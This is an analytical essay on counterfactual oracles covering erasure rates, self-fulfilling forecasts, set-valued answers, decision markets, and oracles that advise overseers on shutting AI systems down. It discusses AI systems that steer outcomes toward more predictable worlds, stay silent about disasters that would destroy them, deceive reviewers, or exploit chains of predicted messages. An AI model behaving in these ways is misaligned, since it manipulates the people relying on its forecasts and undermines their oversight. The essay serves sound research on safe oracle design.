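Random erasures can separate the two because they occur while people are using the oracle. Most predictions on the same subject reach readers and influence events, but the best-scoring prediction still describes what happens if nobody reads it. Rubi and Johannes note that this trains a system to predict as though its answer will stay hidden, even when that is unlikely.

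Rubi and Johannes also distinguish a counterfactual oracle, which describes a world without its answer, from a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its answer when it chooses what to say. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman describes an imaginary world, but may still choose a reply that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise describe a hypothetical world while choosing its words for their effect on the real one. They conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

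An oracle could also be consequence-blind while predicting the real world. Its model of the world might include a computer that is about to publish a forecast, without identifying that forecast as the oracle's own answer. To predict the company's profit, the oracle would have to work out what the computer will publish, which could lead it to a self-fulfilling forecast without aiming for one. LawZero's Predictor is another combination. It is supposed to predict the effects of publishing an answer accurately but have no preference among them. Rubi and Johannes knew of no training method that makes consequence-blindness more likely.

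### How many answers to withhold

In theory, any erasure rate above zero leads to the same best answer, but in practice the rate determines how much the oracle learns. At 1%, an oracle would have to answer 5.2 million questions to collect as many training examples as *AlphaBet* drew from the news. Each example also arrives late, because a forecast about the next three months can't be labeled until those months have passed. Rubi and Johannes list the scheme's drawbacks as expense, delay and the loss of useful information from episodes in which the answer is read. Developers could reduce the expense by training the oracle on settled questions first and using erasures only for what it can't learn from them.

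Raising the erasure rate withholds more answers that people wanted. The closest real case of this trade-off is in medicine, where doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment then changes the outcomes that statisticians would use to update the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that estimates the risk of dangerous blood clots partly from high blood pressure. Patients with high scores receive drugs and have fewer clots. A new score based on their records would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure, and doctors who relied on it would treat too few people.

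Their remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody computes a score. These patients receive the care they would have had before the score existed, and statisticians fit the next version to their outcomes. Unlike the oracle design, the medical scheme makes no hidden prediction for the held-out patients. A simple statistical formula can't change its output depending on whether doctors will read it, so the score doesn't need to be computed before the draw.

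Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work through a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. In a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score that is replaced every five years covers about 400,000 pregnancies. They write the total cost as

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the number of patients and n is the number without a score. Each patient without a score has an expected cost of k₁. Each of the others has an expected cost of k₂(n), which falls as n grows because a larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate. Cost here means the number of cases of pre-eclampsia.

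Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 pregnancies, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method that makes fewer assumptions gave 13,313. These are 2.6% and 3.3% of all the pregnancies. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same at both sizes, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact choice hardly matters near the optimum. The researchers did not have the original patient data. They estimated how accuracy improves with holdout size from synthetic data built to resemble it, so the percentages are a rough guide.

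The same formula can be applied to an oracle. This example uses invented numbers and is not from the medical paper. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, and each withheld answer loses one unit of value. After n erased episodes, errors reduce the value of each answer people read by 25/n units. The answers are therefore worthless after 25 erased episodes, and lose 1% of their value after 2,500.

| Erasure rate | Value lost by withholding answers | Value lost through errors in the answers people read | Total loss |
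|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,475 | 2,575 |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 975 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 225 | 1,225 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |

The best rate is 5%. Doubling it adds 250 units to the loss, while cutting it to 1% adds 1,600. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise erring on the large side for patients, because the loss rises at most steadily above the best size and can rise much faster below it. The example favors the oracle by assuming that all the erased episodes come before anyone reads an answer. An oracle that learned during use would make more errors early on.

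The best number of erasures grows only with the square root of the number of questions. With a million questions, the best erasure rate in the example falls to 0.5%. With 100 questions, it rises to 50%, and the total loss is 75 units out of a possible 100. An oracle that handles a rare kind of question would therefore have to withhold a large share of its answers and would still be inaccurate, unless it could apply what it had learned from more common questions.

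### What the medical experience adds

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that statisticians can't avoid withholding scores from some patients by fitting the new score to patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors often leave patients untreated because their predicted risk is low, so the untreated patients are not a fair sample. An oracle that learns from answers people read but did not act on would have the same problem. People tend to act on alarming answers and ignore dull ones, so the oracle would learn mostly from the dull ones.

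The other shortcut is never to update the model. Scotland's health service used the third version of a score for emergency hospital admissions every month from 2013 to 2023 without changing the model. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* tested a candidate for the fourth version, trained on data up to May 2014, on later dates up to May 2017. Its accuracy did not decline significantly, so a model can evidently work for several years without an update. But the third version was in use throughout that period and may have affected who was admitted, so the test can't show that the new score measures the risk patients would face if no score were used.

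Over longer periods, the risks change. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N, if the model is never updated or is updated using data from treated patients. With holdout sets and sufficiently frequent updates, the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so that eight times as many patients lead to four times the cost.

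They also doubt that statisticians can usually recover the untreated risk from the records of treated patients, because decisions are complex and nobody can say exactly how much the score contributed to each one. A later version of LawZero's Predictor could face the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of the Predictor's published answers into a larger dataset for a later training run. The next Predictor would have a record of those answers, but it would still have to separate their effects from everything else that changed.

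Past scores can still affect a holdout set, because doctors who have used a score for years learn which patients it flags and may treat an unscored patient as the score would have suggested. To avoid this, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose assigning some doctors only unscored patients. An organisation that has read thousands of an oracle's answers could similarly guess what an erased answer said and act on the guess. The outcome would then reflect the oracle's past influence, even though nobody had read the latest answer. Separate teams might help with questions about individual cases, but not with questions about the whole organisation.

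Withholding a useful score from patients also looks unethical. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set confines the harm to a small group, whereas the alternatives leave everyone with a worse score. They find this easier to accept for tooth decay than for a deadly disease. If withholding even one score is unacceptable, k₁ is in effect infinite, and doctors must use a less accurate score. An oracle's erasure rate raises the same problem, because random erasure is as likely to hide an urgent answer as a trivial one.

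## Which questions can it answer, and do the answers hold once people read them?

An oracle that learns from erased episodes can learn only from questions whose answers a machine can score. The machine needs a rule, fixed in advance, for finding out what happened and comparing it with the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore limit questions to things that people can specify carefully and in full. For example, a machine could score a forecast of how many patients a hospital will admit in March, because the hospital's records will contain the number. To score an answer about whether the hospital is well run, people would first have to choose a measurement to stand for that.

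### Outcomes that people have to produce

Some outcomes can be observed only if somebody acts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the doctors plan to try the treatment only when the oracle predicts success, they won't try it after an erasure, because they have seen no prediction. The scorer then has no result to compare with the answer. The oracle earns the same reward whatever it predicts, so it has no reason to be accurate when the doctors do read its answer. To get a useful answer, the doctors must commit to testing the treatment after every erasure. At an erasure rate of 1%, that means an average of one trial per 100 such questions.

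The oracle also has to predict that the doctors will keep this commitment. If it predicts that they will lose interest and cancel the trial, its answer will be a guess about whatever the scorer records in that case. Asking several questions in the same episode is one way to get more from each trial. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this by adding up the scores, so one trial could be used to score separate forecasts of survival, side effects and time in hospital.

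In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, in an online post titled *Contest*. One example in the post shows how to get advice by asking for a forecast. A funder wants to know which of a million possible AI safety projects would do best. The funder commits to picking two of them at random if the answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing the results. The oracle names the project that it predicts would most consistently beat a random rival.

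The post doesn't give a scoring rule, but a simple one would give a score of 1 if the named project was among the two and won, and 0 otherwise. The random pick doesn't depend on the answer, so the oracle does best by naming the strongest project. But the named project has only a 2 in a million chance of being among the two, so at an erasure rate of 1% the scorer could judge an answer about once in 50 million questions. With a shortlist of 20 projects, it could do so once in 1,000. An agent that already understands the arrangement would name the strongest project either way, but a system that has to learn from examples would need the shortlist.

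### What people proposed to ask

Entrants had to say how long an episode would last and how the scorer would calculate the outcome at the end. They could write questions for a counterfactual oracle or for a low-bandwidth oracle, the second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers its designers believe are safe, and people always read its choice.

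The simplest entries for the counterfactual oracle asked about events that would happen anyway, so an erasure required no extra work. One entry suggested giving it the open questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and scoring it by the points its predictions would have earned. Another suggested predicting the votes of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study an issue for months before they vote. The entrant's example was the Irish assembly of 99 citizens that considered abortion law.

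Other entries asked the oracle to predict work that people had not yet done. Wei Dai proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum during some future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the ones readers had rated highest. cousin_it suggested that people commit to waiting a week after any erasure and then writing the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message. When people read the prediction, they would get the benefit of a week's hindsight at the start of the week, without having to write anything.

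Dai also proposed a way to prepare a candidate for a debate. The oracle predicts the transcript, the candidate practises against it, and the oracle predicts the debate again. This continues until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure interrupts it. Each new prediction describes a debate in which nobody has read that prediction but the candidate has studied all the earlier ones.

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. He thought the best questions for a counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work, by finding out what people would have achieved had they done it. Dai won a $350 prize for suggesting such questions. Dai also shared a second $350 prize, for low-bandwidth questions, by proposing a way to find evidence of serious crimes. The other winner of that prize suggested having the oracle pick out weaknesses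 in a plan. The largest remaining prize, $150, went to cousin_it for noticing that a hostile AI could exploit chains of predicted messages.

Nobody built an oracle to try these questions, so the contest shows only what one of the people who proposed the design found promising. The winning idea is limited because the oracle is rewarded for predicting what people would have produced, not for improving on it. People must also be willing to do the work themselves after an erasure. If a question would take a research team a year to answer, the team must be ready to spend that year on it, and the oracle can't be scored until they finish.

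### Answers that survive being read

Predicted work, such as a proof, is still useful after people read it. If the oracle predicts a proof that mathematicians would have found next year, they may read it and never write it themselves. The prediction that they would write it is then false, but the proof is still valid, and they can check it line by line.

Answers also hold for questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not people read it. They introduce the idea for low-bandwidth oracles, but it also applies to counterfactual oracles. In their experiment with 26 companies, publishing the predictions raised every profit by 30%, so all the predicted profits above zero were too low, but the ranking was unchanged. An investor who only wanted to know which company would earn the most would have got the right answer.

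A variation on the experiment shows how much hidden scoring can matter even for such a simple question. Suppose people read only the name of the expected winner, and the named company earns 30% more than it otherwise would, while the others are unaffected. The strongest company would earn 25 without any announcement. A company that would have earned 20 makes 26 if the oracle names it, and wins. An oracle scored on the answers people read would therefore have six correct answers, the companies with baselines from 20 to 25. A counterfactual oracle has only one, the company that would have won anyway, and that answer is still correct after people read it.

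### The objection that the answer describes the wrong world

Readers often need the number itself to be right, and then Heitzig's objection applies. He argues that anyone who has read the answer is not in the world it describes, and never was, since people know when they ask that they will read the reply. Armstrong concedes much of this in *Contest*, where he writes that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its readers because it is about a world they don't live in.

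Heitzig's second point is too strong for a scheme that really erases some answers. When people ask, they don't know whether they will see the answer, and in a small share of episodes they won't. But this doesn't help those who do see it. An investor who read that the company with a baseline profit of 6 would earn 6, and traded on that figure, would have been wrong by 1.8.

The best reply is that people often want to know what would happen if nobody were told. Dai's most general contest entry was to have the oracle predict articles in a future newspaper, partly so that people could prepare for disasters or prevent them. If the oracle predicts a report of a flood and the authorities use that warning to prevent the flood, the prediction will have been useful even though the report never appears.

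An invented example shows what would be lost by insisting on a forecast that stays true. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of overflowing this month if its engineers receive no forecast. Fully lowering the water in advance would cut the risk to 2%. The engineers lower it in proportion to the forecast, from not at all at 0% to fully at 30% or more.

| Forecast the engineers read | What they do | Risk of overflow afterward |
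|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct if nobody reads it) | Lower the water fully | 2% |
| 15.5% (correct after they read it) | Lower it about halfway | 15.5% |

The second forecast is perfectly accurate, but it leaves the risk nearly eight times as high. The engineers might do more if they understood that the 15.5% already allowed for their response, but then the forecast would no longer be correct once they had read it.

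Dai pointed out that the oracle would have no incentive to warn of a disaster that would destroy the oracle or its scorer, because the disaster would also prevent the prediction from being rewarded. Readers might take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

Reassuring answers cause trouble more generally, because they describe a world in which nobody reads the answer and people still take their usual precautions. Suppose the engineers normally watch the water level and lower it in time, so the oracle correctly reports a 2% risk. If they conclude that the dam is safe and send the night crew home, the risk rises to 30%. Their response makes the forecast wrong, as it can with a warning, but here it also increases the danger. To find out whether they need the night crew, the engineers would have to ask what happens without it. Scoring that answer would require them to send the crew home after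 an erasure, which would be reckless at a real dam.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The rival approach is to ask for a self-consistent answer, one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. This avoids the problem of an answer that describes a world where nobody read it, but it creates another problem, because several answers can be self-consistent.

Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy gives the oracle no basis for choosing between them. People would like it to choose the one that is better for humanity, but it would need good values to do that reliably. Part of the appeal of oracles was that they seemed not to need good values.

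Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring forecast is rarely one that stays accurate, so scoring doesn't solve the problem. But suppose some other mechanism limited the oracle in their bank-run example to the three forecasts that do stay accurate, 10%, 60% and 90%. An accurate forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The oracle would therefore score equally well by announcing that the bank will probably survive or that it will probably fail, and what happened to the bank would depend on how the tie was broken.

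Heitzig thinks the real danger in self-consistent answers is the oracle's freedom to choose among them, not its influence on readers. A capable system could use any such freedom to bring about outcomes it preferred, such as a world that is easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes note that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

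### The founder and her investors

Heitzig works through an example in which a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and it affects how much money they provide and how hard everybody works. Without an answer, the chance of success is 40%. After a single number p, it becomes

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36

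The product is zero at 10%, 80% and 90%, so these three forecasts come true. Heitzig chose the remaining numbers to make g rise steadily from 5% to 95%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable because a slightly wrong forecast leads to an outcome nearer the stable value. The forecast of 80% is unstable. If the oracle announces 79%, the chance of success falls to 78.8%, and if it announces 81%, the chance rises to 81.2%.

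If hiding the answer affects the founder in the same way as giving none, a counterfactual oracle reports 40%. Once she and her investors have read this, the chance drops to 31%. If she asks again, a counterfactual oracle describes the world in which she has read the first answer but not the second, so it reports 31%. Reading that lowers the chance to 23%. Further questions would produce answers of 23%, 17% and 14%, and the sequence would approach 10%. (These figures follow from Heitzig's formula, on the assumption that everybody reacts only to the latest answer.)

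The founder would therefore arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction through a series of answers, none of which the oracle chose for its effect. Rubi and Johannes describe the same process when several counterfactual oracles operate at once. Suppose two companies each ask their own oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If one answer would move the price, the other oracle's prediction accounts for that, so only self-consistent pairs of answers can remain stable. Hiding one oracle's answer makes little difference if people can read a similar answer elsewhere.

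### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities and that its designers fix a rule for which set it must report. Requiring only that the outcome lie somewhere in the announced set would be too weak. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% would both pass, so the oracle would still have a choice. The set of all values from 0% to 100% would always pass but give readers no information.

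His stronger rule allows for readers who narrow the set down. An optimistic investor who hears "between 10% and 40%" may act as though the answer were 40%. Each part of the set that people might adopt in this way leads to some chance of success. The announced set must contain all of these chances and no other values. If several sets satisfy this, the oracle must report the smallest.

A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski shows that a smallest set exists. It applies because adding values to a set gives readers more parts to adopt, so the collection of possible results cannot shrink. Heitzig's procedure starts with the empty set and adds values to it. In the startup example, it works as follows.

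1. If the oracle says nothing, the chance of success is 40%, so 40% goes into the set.
2. If people act on 40%, the chance is 31%, so 31% goes in.
3. People might now act on 31% alone, which gives 23%, or on both values together, which gives 27%. Both results go in.
4. The procedure continues in the same way, and the lowest value moves toward 10%.

(The result for both values together depends on a further formula, in which a wider range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back toward 40%.)

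The finished set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, and scattered points up to 40%. The process starts at 40%, and any single forecast between 10% and 80% produces an outcome lower than itself, so the set doesn't include 80% or 90%. If the designers allow only unbroken intervals, the answer is 10% to 40%. Heitzig also gives an even-handed version, the smallest suitable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast, which is 10% to 90%.

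The next table compares what happens to the startup under each answer. Heitzig's paper gives the last figure, and the others follow from its formulas.

| What the founder and investors are told | Chance of success afterward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40% (the counterfactual oracle's answer) | 31% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| Between 10% and 40% (smallest interval) | 22% |
| Between 10% and 90% (even-handed version) | 41% |

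Heitzig's rules leave the oracle nothing to choose, but the designers' choice of rule still matters a great deal. In this example, the even-handed version nearly doubles the startup's chance of success compared with the smallest interval. Heitzig says the choice between them is a real one and leaves open which is better. People at least make that choice once, in public, before they know what anyone will ask.

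The approach also requires much more knowledge than the counterfactual oracle does. To build the set, the system must predict how people would react to many different announcements. Heitzig lists this as an unsolved problem, because the records show only what followed the announcement the oracle actually made. A counterfactual oracle has to predict only what happens when nobody reads its answer, and every erased episode provides an example. Heitzig's work so far is mathematical, and nobody has shown that a trained system could make the predictions the approach requires.

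### Choosing an answer in the open

Bengio and colleagues separate predicting from choosing what to publish. LawZero's Predictor only estimates the effects of publishing a given forecast. A surrounding program, the Scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. If it finds several, it chooses among them using criteria that its designers wrote down and auditors can inspect.

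One permitted rule is to choose the forecast with the lower predicted chance of serious harm. For the bank, this rule would choose 10% over 90%, because a bank run hurts depositors. The system would be influencing events, but by a rule that anyone could read and challenge. The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount.

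The Scaffold must also handle questions that have no self-consistent answer. Suppose the dam's engineers lower the water fully whenever the forecast is above 10%, and otherwise do nothing. A forecast of 10% or less leaves the risk at 30%, while a higher one cuts it to 2%, so no forecast matches the resulting risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast with the smallest error. Here it would be just above 10%, which is about 8 points too high and still leads the engineers to act.

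Rubi and Johannes's warning applies to this design as well, because somebody has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. But choosing among two or three accurate forecasts gives the system far less power than choosing among all possible actions, so a rough definition may be good enough. A more practical concern is that the harm estimates come from the same Predictor. If it misjudges which forecast is more dangerous, the audited rule will select the worse one.

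Heitzig offers the smallest set as another possible criterion for the Scaffold, which requires no definition of harm. This criterion doesn't fit perfectly, because the Scaffold is built to publish a single forecast. It would also ignore consequences that people care about. In the bank example, people may well prefer a rule that openly favours survival to one that is neutral between survival and collapse.

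### Matching the method to the question

Heitzig proves that when reading the answer can't affect the outcome, his set of candidate answers contains only one number, the same one that a counterfactual oracle would give. Developers can train an ordinary forecaster on past events to answer such questions, so erasures add little.

A counterfactual oracle is better when people are deciding whether to intervene, because they need to compare intervening with what would happen otherwise. It is also better for predicting work such as proofs, designs and research papers, which people can judge after reading. It suits questions that ask only for the best option, as long as publishing the answer won't change which option is best.

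Self-consistent answers are better when people must prepare for what will happen after everybody has heard the forecast. Suppose a city publishes a traffic forecast for a holiday weekend, and many drivers change their plans. The police need to know how many cars will be on each road after drivers react. They would send officers to the wrong places if they relied on a forecast that assumed drivers had heard nothing. If there is only one self-consistent forecast, the city can publish it.

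When several forecasts would each hold once people read them, the right method depends on whether people agree about which outcome they want. Almost everyone prefers a bank to survive, so an audited rule can select the forecast that helps it survive. Investors may disagree about share prices, because one's gain can be another's loss, and reporting a set of forecasts avoids favouring either. A wide set can also be informative. A founder who hears "between 10% and 90%" learns little about her startup's prospects, but she learns that they depend heavily on how she and her investors respond.

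## Can the consequences of a shutdown be asked about in this way?

Overseers considering whether to shut down an AI system could ask an oracle what will follow from each choice, what a careful review of the system would conclude, or whether they ought to shut it down. Some of these answers are much easier to score automatically than others. To separate problems of scoring from problems of motive, suppose that the oracle is separate from that system and has an episodic goal, so neither decision benefits it. An AI that answers questions about its own shutdown is a harder case. Research on counterfactual oracles has hardly discussed shutdown, so the shutdown examples below use invented figures and simple arithmetic.

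### Only one of the two futures happens

Suppose the overseers ask the system to estimate how much harm to expect if they shut it down and how much if they leave it on. If the estimates are erased, the overseers decide without having seen either one. The scorer later compares the actual harm with the estimate for the choice they made. It can't check the other estimate, because the overseers didn't make that choice.

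With squared error, the oracle's expected penalty in an erased episode is

q × E[(s − H)² | shutdown] + (1 − q) × E[(k − H)² | no shutdown]

where q is the chance that the overseers shut the system down without having read an answer, s and k are the reported numbers for shutting it down and keeping it on, and H is the harm that follows. If q is zero, the first term disappears, and reporting 200 for the harm of a shutdown costs the oracle no more than reporting 2. This could easily happen in practice. Overseers who are inclined to leave a system on, and would shut it down only if the oracle gave them a reason, will never shut it down after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar warning about medicine: asking whether a treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure.

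The same gap appears in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on what would follow from each of several options, the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that forecasters have no incentive to be accurate about an option that nobody will try. If two forecasters disagree only about that option, any given report earns both the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't be honest for both. An impossibility proof in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), about scoring a decision maker against a second agent, also relies on the restriction that a score may depend on the result of only one of two options.

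### Why decision markets choose at random

Decision markets also give traders a reason to steer the choice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. If the last trader reports honestly, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, and the trader's expected score is 2/9. The company ends up with the worse investment. Chen and colleagues credit the basic observation to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

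Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, let a random draw decide, and divide the forecaster's score by the chosen option's probability. An option with a 5% chance is chosen one time in 20, but its score is then multiplied by 20. On average, each forecast matters as much as if the company were certain to test that option, so a forecaster gains nothing by changing the odds of which option is chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant picks less often, unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

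A counterfactual oracle can't change q, because nobody reads its answer in the episodes that count. Its honest values of s and k are therefore the best ones whenever q lies between 0 and 1, and no division is needed. But the honest value of s is the harm the oracle expects *given that the overseers chose a shutdown*, which can be very different from the harm a shutdown would cause.

### Systems that overseers shut down for a reason

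Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are faulty. The overseers inspect all of them and shut down every system that fails the inspection, but the oracle never sees the results. The inspection fails 90% of the faulty systems and 5% of the sound ones, so the overseers shut down 180 faulty systems and 40 sound ones. Shutting down a faulty system causes 2 units of harm, because people have already stopped relying on it, while shutting down a sound one causes 10. The average harm per shutdown is

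(180 × 2 + 40 × 10) / 220 ≈ 3.5

The oracle reports 3.5, which matches the average outcome in erased episodes. But shutting down one of the 1,000 systems at random would cause an expected harm of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. The oracle's figure is lower because most of the systems that overseers choose to shut down are faulty.

To compare the two choices, suppose leaving a faulty system on causes 12 units of harm and leaving a sound one on causes 4. The average harm per system is then as follows.

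| | Passed inspection (780 systems) | Failed inspection (220 systems) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after a shutdown | 9.8 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Harm if the system stays on | 4.2 | 10.5 | 5.6 |

The oracle reports 3.5 units of harm for shutting a system down and 4.2 for leaving it on. These numbers describe different groups of systems, because overseers shut down the systems that fail inspection and leave on those that pass. They therefore don't show that shutdown is less harmful. For a system that passed inspection, a shutdown more than doubles the harm. Shutting down every system because of these numbers would cause 8.4 units of harm per system, compared with 5.6 for leaving every system on.

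Hanson describes the same trap in *Decision Selection Bias*, with the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only the range of possible share prices with and without a dismissal, while the people who decide act on the actual values. Given what the speculators know, dismissal is the better choice, but the prices they should estimate conditional on each decision make keeping the chief executive look better.

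Critics have used this problem to attack futarchy, Hanson's proposal to run governments by decision markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a society using futarchy makes the wrong choice in a US election. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, argues that careless conditional markets have all the problems of observational studies. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have about half the risk of death, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself might reduce the risk a little.

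Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had been discussing the problem since 1999 and had proposed remedies. One is to let people with the deciders' information trade in the market, and to announce the timing of a decision just before it happens, so that traders need not worry that later evidence will change it. Another is to use prices conditional on decisions made at random.

Overseers can share evidence more easily with an oracle than with a market of strangers. They can give it the inspection results and ask their question once the evidence is complete. In the example, the oracle would then correctly report 3.5 as the harm of shutting down a system that had failed. But overseers never shut down a system that passed, so the oracle's forecast for that case would go unscored. When the evidence settles the decision, sharing it therefore replaces a misleading number with one the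 oracle has no incentive to get right. Overseers also can't share all the evidence this way, because some of what influences people, such as a remark in a meeting, is never written down.

### The price of deciding at random

To learn what both choices would do to both kinds of system, the overseers would sometimes have to act against their own inspection. Suppose that after an erasure they choose at random, following the inspection 95% of the time and doing the opposite 5% of the time. If the oracle can't see the inspection results, dividing by the probability of the choice now corrects for the inspection's influence on which systems are shut down. The scorer divides the penalty by 0.95 when overseers shut down a system that failed, and by 0.05 when they shut down one that passed. Each rare shutdown of a system that passed then also counts for the many such systems that overseers left on,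 and the oracle's best report for the harm of a shutdown becomes 8.4.

These reversals raise the average harm in erased episodes from 4.0 to 4.3 units. With an erasure rate of 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 decisions would be erased, and the draw would reverse two or three of those. About two of the reversals would shut down systems that had passed inspection. The total added harm is small, but so is the amount of evidence, and an organisation that faces ten such decisions a year would need a century to collect it.

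Individual cases could also be much worse than the average. Somebody might have to switch off a hospital's working system because of a random number, or leave on a system that had just failed a safety inspection. Randomising by occasionally not making a planned change is fairly safe for many policies, but leaving a dangerous AI system running could be the worst possible mistake. Overseers would probably, and rightly, override the random draw in such cases, but their choices would then depend on their evidence again, which would bias the forecasts.

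Making reversals rarer reduces the harm they cause but makes the scores more erratic. At 1%, the scorer has to multiply the penalty by 100 whenever a reversal occurs, so a few episodes determine most of what the oracle learns. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities also expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. It suggests asking for forecasts of a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome, and then choosing without a random draw. For a shutdown, the proxy might be the number of failed transactions in a drill where staff switch a system off for ten minutes. They could run the drill on every system, whatever they decided afterwards. But it would reveal little about the third month of a permanent shutdown, and nothing about the harm of leaving the system on.

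Competition between forecasters is another way to avoid random choices. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) analyses two or more forecasters whose scores add up to zero, so one can gain only if another loses. The decision maker takes the option with the most favourable forecast from any of them, and the paper proves that in equilibrium this is the option the decision maker would most prefer. Steering the choice toward an easily predicted option doesn't help a forecaster, since the rivals can predict it just as easily. However, the forecasts have to affect the decision in the scored episodes, which erasures are designed to prevent.

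Random shutdowns therefore make most sense for an organisation that runs thousands of similar services and can restart any of them within minutes, and least sense for a single powerful system whose shutdown, or continued operation, might be disastrous.

### Forecasting what a review would find

Overseers can avoid random shutdowns by asking the oracle what a careful review of the system would conclude. They commit to holding a full review after every erasure, with reviewers who never see the oracle's answer, and the scorer compares that answer with the reviewers' verdict. The review takes place whether or not a shutdown follows, so there is always a verdict to score the answer against. When people read the answer, they get an estimate of a verdict that a panel might have needed months to reach. In his contest, Armstrong favoured using the oracle this way to speed up difficult human work.

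The forecast covers only what the reviewers would have found. Suppose they report a fault in 90% of systems with obvious faults, 30% of those with subtle faults, and 10% of those with deeply hidden faults, which is also how often they wrongly report a fault in a sound system. An oracle that knows the system's true condition scores best by forecasting the rate for that condition.

| True condition of the system | Best forecast that the review will report a fault |
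|---|---|
| Sound | 10% |
| Obvious fault | 90% |
| Subtle fault | 30% |
| Deeply hidden fault | 10% |

An oracle that was certain of a deeply hidden fault would still report 10%, the same as it would for a sound system. Reporting 100% to warn readers would increase its expected squared error from 0.09 to 0.90. Readers who knew the detection rates could infer something from a forecast of 30%, but people rarely know how often reviews miss faults, because nobody records the missed ones.

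The forecast also reflects the reviewers' other weaknesses. An accurate oracle accounts for any reluctance to condemn a profitable system. If the system under review is good at deceiving the reviewers, the oracle predicts that they will be deceived, and the overseers would then read a reassuring forecast about a system they needed to be warned about.

A better review makes for a better forecast. Reviewers who meet two years later may know about faults that nobody could have found at the start. But some faults show up only while a system is running, so if the overseers shut it down before then, the reviewers may never learn of them. The forecast would again depend on whether the overseers shut the system down.

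The overseers could also ask the oracle to predict the text of the review. The predicted text might include a particular log entry to look at or a test that the system would fail. The overseers could check the entry or run the test themselves, and the result would be evidence even if the real reviewers would have reached the wrong verdict. This is probably the most useful form of the question, though the oracle still has no incentive to mention anything the reviewers would have missed.

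### Whether overseers ought to shut the system down

No later observation can settle whether overseers should have shut a system down, so the scorer has no true value to compare with the answer. Records may show how many people lost a service and how many accidents happened, but they don't show how much lost service is worth accepting to prevent an accident, or how much weight to give a small risk of catastrophe that never materialised. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about the decision.

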